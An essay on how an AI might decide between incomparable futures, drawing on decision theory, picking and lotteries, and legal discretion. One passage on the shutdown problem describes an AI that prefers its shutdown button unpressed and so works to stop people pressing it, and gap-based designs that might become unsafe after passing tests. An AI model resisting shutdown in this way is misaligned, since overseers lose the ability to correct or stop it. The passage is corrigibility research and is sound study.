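An AI that finds a gap between Long Lives and Linked Minds still has to act, and the simplest way to program it is to have it record a tie. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post about agents with incomplete preferences, calls it "reasonable-seeming" to give two options the same utility when the agent has no preference between them. This approach fails once there is a third option. There is a gap between Linked Minds and the original Long Lives, which scores 9 for length, and also between Linked Minds and the version of Long Lives that scores 9.2. If the AI records both gaps as ties, the two versions of Long Lives must also be tied, because options equal to the same option are equal to each other. But the version that scores 9.2 is clearly better than the original.

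The mistake can also involve large differences. Every version of Long Lives that scores between about 7.4 and 11.4 for length is in a gap with Linked Minds, so the AI would have to count all of them as equally good. Choosing the numbers more carefully doesn't help, as Doody shows in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* with a similar case about holidays. Any numbers that rank the improved Long Lives above the original must also rank the improved version above Linked Minds or the original below it.

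Gaps and ties are easy to confuse because they look alike in a single choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that an agent with complete preferences would be no easier to exploit if we relabelled all its ties as gaps. The difference appears only when we make one option slightly better or worse, which would break a tie but might leave a gap.

### Rules for choosing when nothing is best

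The usual rule is to choose an option that is at least as good as every alternative. In a gap, no option meets that standard. Amartya Sen's weaker rule allows any option that no available alternative beats. Isaac Levi's rule is stricter than Sen's and allows only options that are best on at least one permissible weighting.

If the two futures are the only options, both rules permit either one. The rules can differ when a compromise is also available. Suppose that in a third future, Middle Way, people live for several centuries and can share moods but not memories, and it scores 6.2 for both length and connection.

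| Weight on length | Long Lives | Linked Minds | Middle Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Long Lives does not beat Middle Way at a weight of 0.4, and Linked Minds does not beat it at 0.6, so Sen's rule permits Middle Way. Levi's rule forbids it, because on every weighting some other future scores higher. Doody's dessert example has the same structure. An apple pie is the most delicious, a bowl of blueberries is the healthiest, and a cantaloupe cake is only slightly more delicious than the blueberries and only slightly healthier than the pie. No reasonable way of balancing health against taste ranks the cake first.

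Levi's rule doesn't exclude all compromises. If Middle Way scored 6.6 for both, it would be best at weights between 0.48 and 0.52, and the rule would permit it. The case for the rule is that someone who chooses the 6.2 version has certainly passed up something better, even if there is no fact about which future that was. One argument for Sen's rule is that Middle Way never scores below 6.2, while each of the others can fall to 6.0. But this kind of caution makes most sense when one weighting is correct and nobody knows which, and in a gap there is no correct weighting. The case for Middle Way is stronger if the problem is disagreement. If Ana uses a weight of 0.6 and Ben uses 0.4, they both rank it second, and each may accept it more readily than the other's favourite.

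### Decisions under indeterminacy

If "better" is vague, the AI has to act although no fact settles which future is better. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies this kind of choice through an example of Peter van Inwagen's. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, which will disrupt him so badly that it will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays $100 now, which he would otherwise spend on a few last parties. Williams gives the outcomes these utilities:

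| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of surviving, he could calculate an expected utility of 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. In the original case he has no probabilities to calculate with, and he can't work out which column applies even though he already knows everything there is to know.

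Alpha might always invest, always refuse, invest only if the prize is large enough, or sometimes invest and sometimes refuse the same offer. Williams thinks that always refusing treats Omega as a stranger and always investing treats Omega as Alpha himself, although it is indeterminate which he is. Investing above some threshold makes sense if truth comes in degrees, or if there is a hidden fact about whether Alpha survives. People who reject both ideas are left with sometimes investing and sometimes refusing. On Williams's account, a rational agent arbitrarily settles the indeterminacy one way and acts on that. He calls this an anti-compromise position, and it would lead an AI to choose Long Lives or Linked Minds but never the 6.2 version of Middle Way. His *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016) extends the account to choices in which a person's own values conflict.

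These arbitrary choices constrain later ones, which prevents an agent from undoing its earlier actions. Williams considers two ways to understand the constraint. The agent may stay undecided and merely keep a record of its choices so that its actions don't conflict, or it may form a real judgement on an arbitrary basis.

An AI that made up its mind in this way could soon lose the gaps in its ranking. Suppose it starts with a range of weights on length from 0.4 to 0.6, picks Linked Minds over Long Lives, and takes this to exclude all weights above 0.5. If each later pick also halved the remaining range, the range would be about 0.0002 wide after ten picks in all. The AI would then rank almost every pair of futures, based on ten arbitrary decisions that nobody may have noticed at the time.

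### Two buttons and a fair coin

Gaps also cause trouble when an agent doesn't know which outcome it will get. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses people who have no preference between two things and still have none after either is slightly improved. In Hare's best-known case, a coin toss determines which prize is in which of two boxes. A similar case for the two futures involves two buttons and a fair coin that has already landed out of sight. The first button adds a healthy year to every life, which raises the length score of either future by 0.01.

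| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First button | Long Lives plus a year | Linked Minds plus a year |
| Second button | Linked Minds | Long Lives |

Must an AI press the first button, or may it press either?

A simple calculation supports the first button. The scores of Long Lives and Linked Minds add up to 13 on every weighting, so the second button has an expected score of 6.5 whatever the weight on length. The first button's expected score is 6.504 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.506 at 0.6, and it stays above 6.5 at every weight in between. Prospectism is the view that an agent should prefer whatever has the higher expected utility on every acceptable ranking, and Doody reports that Hare cautiously favours it.

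The same answer follows without scores. Each button gives a 50 per cent chance of each future, and the first adds a year to both. According to the principle of stochastic dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that this principle applies even when some outcomes cannot be compared, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend it against the main objections.

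Those objections start from what the AI would think if it could see the coin. If it saw heads, it would compare Linked Minds with Long Lives plus a year and have no preference. If it saw tails, it would again have none. So it knows that it would be free to press either button if it saw the coin, and it seems strange that it should lose this freedom because it can't. Adam Bales and his co-authors turned this thought into a principle called Competitiveness: an agent may choose an option if, however things turn out, no alternative leads to an outcome the agent prefers.

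Doody replies that the principle's resemblance to a familiar one, that an agent may choose an option whose outcome is always at least as good as the alternatives', is misleading. If two options are each always at least as good as the other, they are worth exactly the same in every situation, so nothing could make one permissible and the other not. But options may differ in many ways that matter when all we know is that neither is ever worse than the other.

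Doody gives a more troublesome case for prospectism, in which it forbids an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. We can build an example by replacing the coin with a fair three-way draw. In the first two results, the buttons work as before, except that the first button's bonus is a full point of length, which is still too small to close the gap. In the third result, both buttons produce Long Lives, and the second button adds the 0.01. Pressing the second button therefore never leads to the worse outcome, and it leads to the better one on the third result. But the first button has the higher expected score on every permissible weighting, so prospectism requires it. Doody finds it implausible that pressing the second would be irrational. *Hard Choices Made Harder* goes on to show that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy all of a handful of individually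 plausible constraints.

We therefore have to give up something plausible, and the case for the first button seems stronger. Suppose that 1,000 isolated colonies each had their own coin and pair of buttons. Pressing either button in every colony would produce about 500 colonies of each kind, but with the first button everyone would live a year longer. Someone could accept this and still insist that a single choice for all of humanity is different, but they would have to explain why an AI should ignore the extra year in that choice when it obviously should count it across a thousand colonies.

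### The money pump

According to a well-known argument, gaps in a ranking are irrational because they expose an agent to sure losses. Like the people in Broome's series of choices, an AI about to bring about Long Lives might accept an offer to switch to Linked Minds, and then another to switch to a version of Long Lives with 999 years. Every life would then be a year shorter, with nothing gained in return. This could happen even if the AI knew about both offers from the start. Such arguments are called money pumps because a trader could charge the agent for a series of trades that takes it back to where it started.

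This pump is not very alarming, since nothing compels the AI to accept either offer. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would avoid it by refusing the first switch, which might lead to something worse than Long Lives and cannot lead to anything better. His own argument uses that caution against the agent. It faces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
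|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long Lives with 999 years | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Long Lives with 998 years | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Linked Minds | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | a slightly worse Linked Minds | keeps Long Lives with 1,000 years |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, it has no preference, so it might accept or decline. If it declines offer 3, it could end up with the worse version of Linked Minds and could not get anything better than Linked Minds, so, being cautious, it accepts. Offer 2 is then a choice between 998 years and Linked Minds, and again it might choose either. So if it declines offer 1, it could end up with 998 years and could not get anything better than 999. The cautious agent accepts 999 years at once, although it could have kept 1,000 by declining every offer.

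In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that an agent can protect itself by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In the simple pump, an AI that gave up 1,000 years for Linked Minds would refuse the switch to 999 years. In Gustafsson's sequence, an AI that declined Linked Minds at offer 3 would refuse the worse version at offer 4. It can then safely decline offer 3, so it no longer has reason to accept offer 1 as a precaution. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and it knows in advance what it will be offered.

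Without the last condition, the policy can give an absurd result. Suppose the AI gives up 1,000 years for Linked Minds, and then Linked Minds unexpectedly becomes impossible, leaving only 999 years or human extinction. Followed to the letter, the policy would rule out 999 years. Thornley could say that the agent's loss comes from missing information, not from the gaps in its preferences, since an agent with complete preferences can also regret a choice after a surprise.

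Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general rule and proves that it also works under uncertainty. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that it disprefers to another, and avoids continuing with a plan that was worse than one available earlier. Petersen shows that such an agent can't be forced into a certain loss and won't drift into one. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, likewise concludes from a puzzle about scuba-diving and safari holidays that someone can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

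Gustafsson had already considered agents that stick to their plans. He objects that at offer 4, the better version of Linked Minds is gone, and what the agent could have had earlier is irrelevant to its choice. If the agent has no preference between the two remaining options, abandoning its plan would not be irrational. He also thinks it irrational for an agent to care about not having been exploited as an end in itself.

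Gustafsson may be right that abandoning the plan would not be irrational. But an agent loses a year only if it actually abandons the plan, and an AI that reliably follows Thornley's policy doesn't. Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, whereas AI developers need to know what a capable system will do. For their purpose, it is enough that the policy is available and that the system loses nothing by following it. The policy does require a good memory. If one copy of an AI turned down 1,000 years and another copy, with no record of this, was offered 999, the pair could still lose a year together.

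### Whether capable agents would fill their gaps

Even if an agent could lose something by having gaps in its preferences, it would not necessarily fill them. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the agent must also be able to notice the flaw, want to avoid the losses and be able to change its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to be worth attention. AI Impacts concludes that AI systems face some pressure to become more coherent, but that it may often be too weak to matter. Thornley's and Petersen's results weaken this pressure further, because they give an agent a way to avoid the losses without filling the gaps.

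If the pressure succeeded, the change might be hard to see. AI Impacts imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, and expects it to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. An AI that began by permitting every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 might similarly settle on 0.52. Each of its choices would still fit some permissible weighting, but it would now always produce Long Lives rather than Linked Minds and report that Long Lives was better.

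Petersen's rule could conceivably have the same effect, since an agent that has adopted a plan behaves predictably. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. When options come up that the agent had never thought of, its earlier choices can restrict it somewhat, but Petersen proves that some sets of options remain unranked however many choices it makes.

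A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that the agent then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that the agent's choices still don't fit a complete ranking. Offered Linked Minds, Long Lives and an improved Long Lives, it may pick Linked Minds on one occasion and the improved Long Lives on another, so it doesn't strictly prefer either. But it isn't indifferent between them, because offered only Linked Minds and the original Long Lives, it may pick the original. This reply is convincing as an account of what the agent prefers, but it is less reassuring to people who have to live with the one plan the agent carries out.

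The critic also suggested that an agent with gaps is like a committee whose members would gain by making deals. One member might put a weight of 0.4 on length and another 0.6, with the rest on connection, and each can veto any change. One proposal adds 3 points of length and removes 2.5 of connection, and another does the reverse. Each proposal raises one member's total by 0.8 and lowers the other's by 0.3, so one member vetoes each. If they accepted the two together, both members would gain 0.5, and they would be acting much like a single agent with a weight of 0.5. This is a better reason than the money pump to expect gaps to close, because the deal brings a real benefit. But an agent that follows Petersen's rule and foresees both proposals would accept the package anyway, since it is better on every weighting, and could still have no verdict on either proposal alone.

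Much of this debate comes from research on how to build AI systems that let people switch them off. Benavoli and colleagues summarise Thornley's proof of why this is difficult. An AI that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed, and an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems gaps between outcomes in which they shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to give anything up for an earlier or later shutdown. If capable agents tended to fill their gaps, such a system could become unsafe after it had passed its tests. Petersen agrees with the critic that gaps are not sufficient, and that Thornley's further requirements on how the agent chooses are also needed. In their 2025 paper, Benavoli and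 colleagues instead solve the shutdown problem by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the AI's other tasks, which requires a trumping relation between values rather than a gap.

None of these arguments shows that a capable agent must have a complete ranking, but many systems may have one because of how they are built. A reward model that gives every answer a single number has a complete ranking from the start, even if no one ever tries to exploit it. An AI could keep gaps in its ranking only if its developers gave it some way to represent them, such as a range of weightings, and did not average that range into one number before the AI acted.

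## Picking without reasons, and deciding by lottery

Sen's and Levi's rules can leave an agent with several permitted options, and it must still take one of them. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined how people do this in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). By their definition, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, someone chooses when "the differences in one's preferences" determine what she takes, and picks when her preferences are symmetrical. A shopper may choose soup over beans, then pick one of forty identical cans of soup. Sunstein thinks picking is very common, partly because it is easier than choosing, and that government officials should sometimes pick too.

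Philosophers have long worried that a fully rational agent could not pick at all. In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because nothing favours either bale. Champagne (2015) recounts in *Don't Be an Ass* that al-Ghazali had earlier described a man with two equally tempting dates and concluded that people must have a capacity to tell similar things apart. Leibniz denied that anyone is ever in this position, because he thought that perceptions too small to notice always incline us towards one option.

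Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser separate the question of whether to take a can from the question of which can to take. The shopper has a reason to take a can, because she would rather have one than none. She has no reason to take this can instead of the one next to it, but she doesn't need such a reason, since either would serve her equally well. A donkey that starved would be ignoring its reason to eat, which was the best reason it had.

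Something must still make her hand go to one can. Champagne is willing to credit people with a special power of picking, and criticises Jon Elster for suggesting that one option may be more noticeable, on the grounds that such a cause would turn picking into choosing. But a cause need not be a reason. If sunlight on one bale catches the donkey's eye, the sunlight explains where the donkey goes, but it isn't the donkey's reason for wanting the hay. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, likewise describes picking as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons when reasons fail to single out an option.

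Machines can get stuck much as the donkey does. *Buridan's Principle*, written by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1984, connects the story with the arbiter problem in computing. A circuit may take a very long time to register which of two signals came first if they arrive almost together. A rule to favour the left-hand signal in close cases doesn't remove the difficulty, because the circuit must then determine whether the case is close. Engineers can make long delays extremely rare, so the problem is no reason to expect an AI to get stuck choosing between two futures.

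### From identical cans to different lives

The 1977 paper also applied picking to options that differ. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes two of its cases. In one, treasure lies behind one of two doors that look the same, so the options differ enormously but nobody can tell which is which. In the other, a traveller could compare hotels in detail but picks one to save time. The people in both cases lack information, whereas someone facing a gap may know everything about the options.

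In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay extends picking to such cases. Kay calls a choice permissive when the facts about the options don't compel any particular selection, whether the options are equal, on a par or incomparable. A person can then toss a coin, take whichever ice cream is furthest to the left, or take the flavour she happens to like. Kay argues that once a person's reasons have run out, rationality permits her to choose what she likes, even if liking something is not itself a reason to choose it.

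Champagne thinks it doesn't matter whether the options are two cans of soup or a can and a banana, as long as the agent wants them equally. That is right about ties, but Long Lives and Linked Minds are not tied. Nobody loses anything when the shopper picks one can over another, but people lose 5 points of length if an AI picks Linked Minds and 5 points of connection if it picks Long Lives. Either loss could be large even though neither option is better.

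This may be part of why picking seems wrong in hard choices. Yang (2025), in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose*, argues that philosophers have looked for the explanation only in how the options compare. There may also be a reason to choose rather than pick that comes from the choice itself, not from any of the options. For example, Sartre's student might owe it to his mother not to leave her on the toss of a coin, even if leaving would be no worse than staying. A tourist torn between Lisbon and Barcelona has no such obligation to either city.

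Yang's proposal explains the difference between these cases without claiming that the student's options compare in some special way. But it also seems to require the student to do something he can't. If choosing means taking an option because a reason favours it, and no reason favours either option, he can't choose even if he has strong reason to. He would need a new reason, such as the one Chang thinks people create by committing to an option.

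### Hunches and lotteries

Picking is easy to confuse with other ways of deciding without explicit reasons. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes picking, randomising, deferring and judging, and his earlier paper separates picking from acting on a hunch. People who sort day-old chicks by sex can be very accurate without being able to say how they do it. Their hunches respond to real differences between the birds, so ignoring those hunches would waste information, whereas a pick carries no such information. If an AI leans towards Long Lives because of something it has learned but can't articulate, it has a hunch and should not treat that leaning as a coin toss.

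Unlike picking, a formal lottery fixes the chances beforehand and leaves the result to a process nobody controls. A shopper who picks one of several equally good cans doesn't know how likely she was to take that one, and she could justify her pick only by saying that any can would do. A person who runs a lottery can give the same answer and also justify the procedure.

One justification for a lottery is fairness. In a 1990 essay, John Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, where a claim is a duty owed to a particular person. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single kidney. Only one can have it, but a lottery gives both an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the kidney itself. A doctor who picked a patient without a lottery might do just as much good, but the other patient would receive nothing in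 recognition of an equal claim. Broome's account explains why people hold lotteries to allocate kidneys but not to choose between cans of soup, which have no claim to be chosen.

Futures have no claims either, so if fairness calls for a lottery, it must be because of what the AI owes to people like Ana and Ben. That affects how the lottery should work. Suppose 900 people in a community of 1,000 want Long Lives and 100 want Linked Minds. A coin toss between the futures gives the 100 as much chance of getting their way as the 900. Drawing one person's name and following her wishes gives each person an equal chance of deciding, and gives Long Lives a 90 per cent chance. If nobody prefers one future to the other, it is hard to see whose claim a lottery would satisfy.

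Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* that lotteries are valuable because they keep out bad reasons. If an official allocates school places by lot, there is no point in bribing her, and she can't favour her friends' children even unconsciously. But a lottery keeps out good reasons too, so it is suitable only after the decision-maker has taken those into account. An AI that has correctly found a gap has already done this. But if it has counted too many weightings as permissible, one future may really be better, in which case a fair lottery has a 50 per cent chance of producing the worse one.

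### Decisions that remake the chooser

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Picking is at the small end of the scale, and what she calls opting is at the large end. Someone who opts knowingly makes an irreversible decision that will transform her core beliefs and desires. The option she rejects remains significant to her, perhaps as a standard for judging how her life has gone. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

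A person making a life-changing decision can reason only from her current beliefs and desires, but she will have different ones when she lives with the result. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) mentions a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. It is unclear whether to judge his decision by what he wanted before he had the child or by what he wanted afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* counts Ullmann-Margalit's work among the forerunners of L. A. Paul's account of such experiences.

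If reasons can't settle these decisions, perhaps people simply pick. *Picking and Choosing* ended by suggesting that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are", and Ben-Menahem considers this the paper's most important claim. But even if people do pick their lives, picking a life is not as harmless as picking a can of soup in a supermarket. A shopper who gets a dented can loses the price of the soup and can buy another tomorrow. People assigned to Linked Minds by a coin toss could not go back, and might have become people who wouldn't want to.

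Ullmann-Margalit advises breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. For example, an academic offered a chair in a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year before deciding. This approach doesn't suit either future. Volunteers could link their minds for a weekend, but they couldn't give back the memories they had received, and nobody could sample the 900th year of Long Lives without living through the first 899. Small steps can also lead to what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, in which a series of minor decisions adds up to a major one that nobody noticed making. Residents of a town who shared their thoughts for one more minute a day each month could drift into Linked Minds.

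Ben-Menahem argues that people can have reasons for such deep changes. People have given up communism, or life on a kibbutz, after seeing where it led, and they could judge the results without setting aside all their values. This seems true, but it depends on people being able to leave. If a lottery made an irreversible choice for everyone, they would lose that chance to correct a mistake.

Ullmann-Margalit restricted her account to personal decisions and set aside those that officials make for others, such as going to war. An AI that picked a future would be more like the official, because it would transform billions of people without necessarily changing itself, and none of those people would have accepted the gamble.

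### What people do when they pick

Maoz and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested whether arbitrary and deliberate choices look different in the brain. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In deliberate rounds, participants pressed a key to decide which charity would receive $1,000. In arbitrary rounds, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants took an average of 2.33 seconds to make deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds to make arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

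The researchers looked for the readiness potential, a gradual build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a movement. Some scientists have taken it as evidence that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but was absent, or at least much weaker, before deliberate ones. Maoz and colleagues think it reflects random fluctuations in brain activity that build up until they trigger a movement. On their account, these fluctuations determine which key a person presses when nothing is at stake, but the values of the charities mostly determine deliberate choices.

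This fits the idea that picking relies on a cause unrelated to reasons. But the experiment made choices arbitrary by removing their consequences, so it shows little about picking when the stakes are high. The closest it came to a gap was a deliberate choice between two charities that a participant had rated about equally. Participants took longer over these choices (2.52 seconds, against 2.13 for easy ones) and again showed no clear readiness potential. So they don't seem to have decided between similarly rated charities in the way they did when the money was split.

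The economist Steven Levitt studied picking with much higher stakes. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), he invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on a website. They tossed more than 20,000 coins, over dilemmas ranging from hair colour to divorce. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) reports that on important questions, such as whether to quit a job, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change, and were happier six months later, than people whose coin came up for keeping things as they were.

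Because the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike before the toss, so the difference is unlikely to mean only that happier people make more changes. The difference also suggests that many of these people were not in a gap, at least regarding happiness. If change and the status quo had offered them equally good prospects of happiness, the coin's instruction should have made no difference on average. They may have been too cautious and needed a prompt to change. However, they gave their reports after changing their lives, and Ullmann-Margalit would ask whether they were still judging by the same standards. They were also free to ignore the coin, whereas a population would not be free to ignore a future that an AI had picked for it.

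Some people randomise on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants to choose between lotteries with known odds, and paid them for one randomly selected round. When the same question came up three times at long intervals, 90 per cent of participants gave different answers to at least some questions. Carelessness or a change of mood could explain this, but 71 per cent still did so when the three repetitions came one after another and they had been told to expect them. Of this 71 per cent, 79 per cent said afterwards that they had varied their answers deliberately, often to hedge. In some questions, participants could pay a small fee to settle the choice by coin flip, and 29 per cent did so at least once.

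They randomised almost exclusively when neither lottery was clearly better, which was not always when the lotteries' expected values were closest. In one question from *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) offered participants a sure sum or an even chance of $20 or nothing, and let them set the probability of receiving each. On average, participants mixed the two for every sure sum from $5.30 to $11.90. Someone with ordinary complete preferences might mix them at the one sum where they were tied, but an extra dollar would break the tie. A range this wide therefore suggests incomplete preferences, although Agranov and Ortoleva note that people with complete preferences could also have a taste for mixing. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible explanations and found that incomplete preferences accounted for only a small share of the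 mixing.

The two futures show why a person might want to hedge. One model that Agranov and Ortoleva use assumes that people judge each option by the least favourable of several ways of valuing it. Applied to the permissible weightings, this gives:

| Option | Weight on length 0.4 | Weight on length 0.6 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Lives | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Linked Minds | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
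| Fair coin toss between them | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A cautious person would therefore prefer the coin toss to either future. But its advantage disappears as soon as the coin lands, because everyone then lives in a future that scores 6.0 on one of the weightings. Hedging makes more sense over many separate choices. If 1,000 colonies each tossed their own coin, their average score would be close to 6.5 whatever the weighting.

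### When an AI picks

A language model that picks between options without a reason does not give them equal chances. It gives each possible next word a probability, then either samples from those probabilities or takes the most likely word. Anything in the question can affect the probabilities, including the order of the options. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. By changing which answer came first, they could make Vicuna win on 66. The order mattered more when the two answers were close in quality, which is also when a model is most likely to be picking. Both models are now obsolete, and current ones may be less sensitive to order, but developers can check by asking each question twice with the options swapped.

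This test also helps to tell a pick from a hunch. If a model favours whichever of Long Lives and Linked Minds comes first, it isn't responding to anything about the futures. Its tendency also differs from the taste for vanilla that Kay thinks a person may follow when her reasons run out, because that person eats the ice cream herself, while an AI's users have to live with what it picks.

Shoppers are also influenced by position, which is why firms pay for prominent places on the shelf. But shoppers stand in different places and look in different directions, so their picks partly cancel out. Copies of one model can all share the same habit. Suppose a million people each ask an AI to send $100 to one of two equally deserving charities, and always list them alphabetically. With a fair coin for each person, the number of picks for the first charity would average 500,000, with a standard deviation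 of

√(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500

The charities would therefore almost certainly receive amounts within a few hundred thousand dollars of each other. If the model took the first option 60 per cent of the time, the first charity would receive $60 million and the second $40 million. No single donor could complain, since each pick would be permissible, but together the picks would amount to a policy of favouring charities whose names come early in the alphabet.

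The same could happen with choices like the one Raz describes between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If many people torn between the two followed the same AI's picks, a country could end up with noticeably fewer musicians, even though nobody had judged music the worse career. Shared habits are sometimes useful, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. But where people don't need to coordinate, a developer can easily avoid the problem by having the model call a random number generator separately for each person.

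Separate draws can't help with Long Lives and Linked Minds, because only one future can happen. If a model tends to take the first option, whoever writes the question can decide the future by choosing which option to list first. A public lottery with announced odds would remove that power, in line with Stone's argument. But it would not address Yang's concern, because people might still have reason to want somebody to choose how they will live, even if neither future is better.

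## How judges decide cases the law does not settle

Courts seldom decide cases by chance. In 2007, Virginia's highest court removed a judge from office partly because he had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. People expect judges to have reasons for their decisions, even in disputes that no law clearly covers. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such reasons always exist, and legal systems have had quite different rules for what judges should do when reasons seem to be missing.

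### Hart's settled core and open edge

In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, and people can follow it in such cases without asking an official. It is unclear whether the rule also covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about borderline cases "open texture", a term he took from Waismann. Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Hart used the term for something closer to ordinary vagueness.

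Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle every borderline case in advance. They don't know every combination of circumstances that may arise, and so they haven't fully settled what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than driving there, but not whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in toy cars, because nobody had thought of toy cars. When a case about toy cars comes up, a judge has to weigh quiet against that pleasure, and her decision makes the rule's aim more definite. Similarly, people who have always wanted both long lives and close relationships may never have settled how much of one they would give up for the other.

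Hart thought that a judge has a real choice when a rule does not settle a case, but he did not think she chooses arbitrarily. She asks whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in relevant respects. He compared her to a regulator setting a "fair rate" for an industry. Some rates are clearly extortionate and others ruinously low, but between them the regulator looks for a reasonable compromise rather than a single correct figure.

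Hart also rejected the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. An official scorer's rulings in a game are final, but he can still get the score wrong, because he is supposed to apply a scoring rule. He could not be wrong in a game of "scorer's discretion", where the score was whatever he chose to announce. Hart thought a judge is usually like the ordinary scorer.

Lon Fuller doubted that words alone fix even the plain cases. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, discusses Fuller's example of a military truck in perfect working order that some citizens want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles excludes it. Fuller thought a judge could find out only by asking what the rule was for. A rule's purpose can make a case that looked clear doubtful, as well as settle one that looked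 open.

### Dworkin's principles and his ideal judge

Ronald Dworkin began a long attack on Hart's account in 1967. As the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2007) explains in *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in weak senses, since they must use their judgement and sometimes have the final say. He denied that they have strong discretion, which an official has when no binding standard directs them to one answer. In Dworkin's example, a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to judge who they are, but the order still binds him. If he is told to take any five men, he has strong discretion.

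Dworkin's main evidence was that judges rely on principles as well as rules. In 1960, a New Jersey court held a carmaker liable for injuries from a defective car even though the buyer had signed away the right to claim. No rule clearly allowed the court to ignore what he had signed, so it relied on principles, including one that car manufacturers have special obligations to the public, and found that these outweighed freedom of contract. In Dworkin's sense, a rule decides any case it applies to, while a principle has weight and can be outweighed by another. If principles are part of the law, the law still binds a judge when no rule settles the case.

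Hart later admitted that he should have said more about principles, but he denied having claimed that the law contains only all-or-nothing rules. Principles also don't rule out strong discretion, unless their weights favour one answer. Suppose a judge may give freedom of contract any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and give the rest to protecting buyers. She must then consider both principles, but they may not settle who wins. Roger Shiner argues that nobody can establish that courts are free of binding standards. Even if he is right, standards can bind a judge without determining a single result.

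Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman learning and patience, to show how principles could settle a case. Hercules works out which political theory best justifies the whole body of settled law and decides each new case as that theory requires. The theory must fit past decisions, meaning that someone who held it would have enacted much of the existing law, and it should be sound as political morality. Dorf (2013) points out in *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* that Hercules decides alone and does not have to persuade other judges or the public.

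### The right-answer thesis

According to Dworkin's right-answer thesis, nearly every hard case in a developed legal system has a correct answer, even if lawyers never agree on it. His example in *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin 1978) is a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tim contests it, and the community is divided over whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious.

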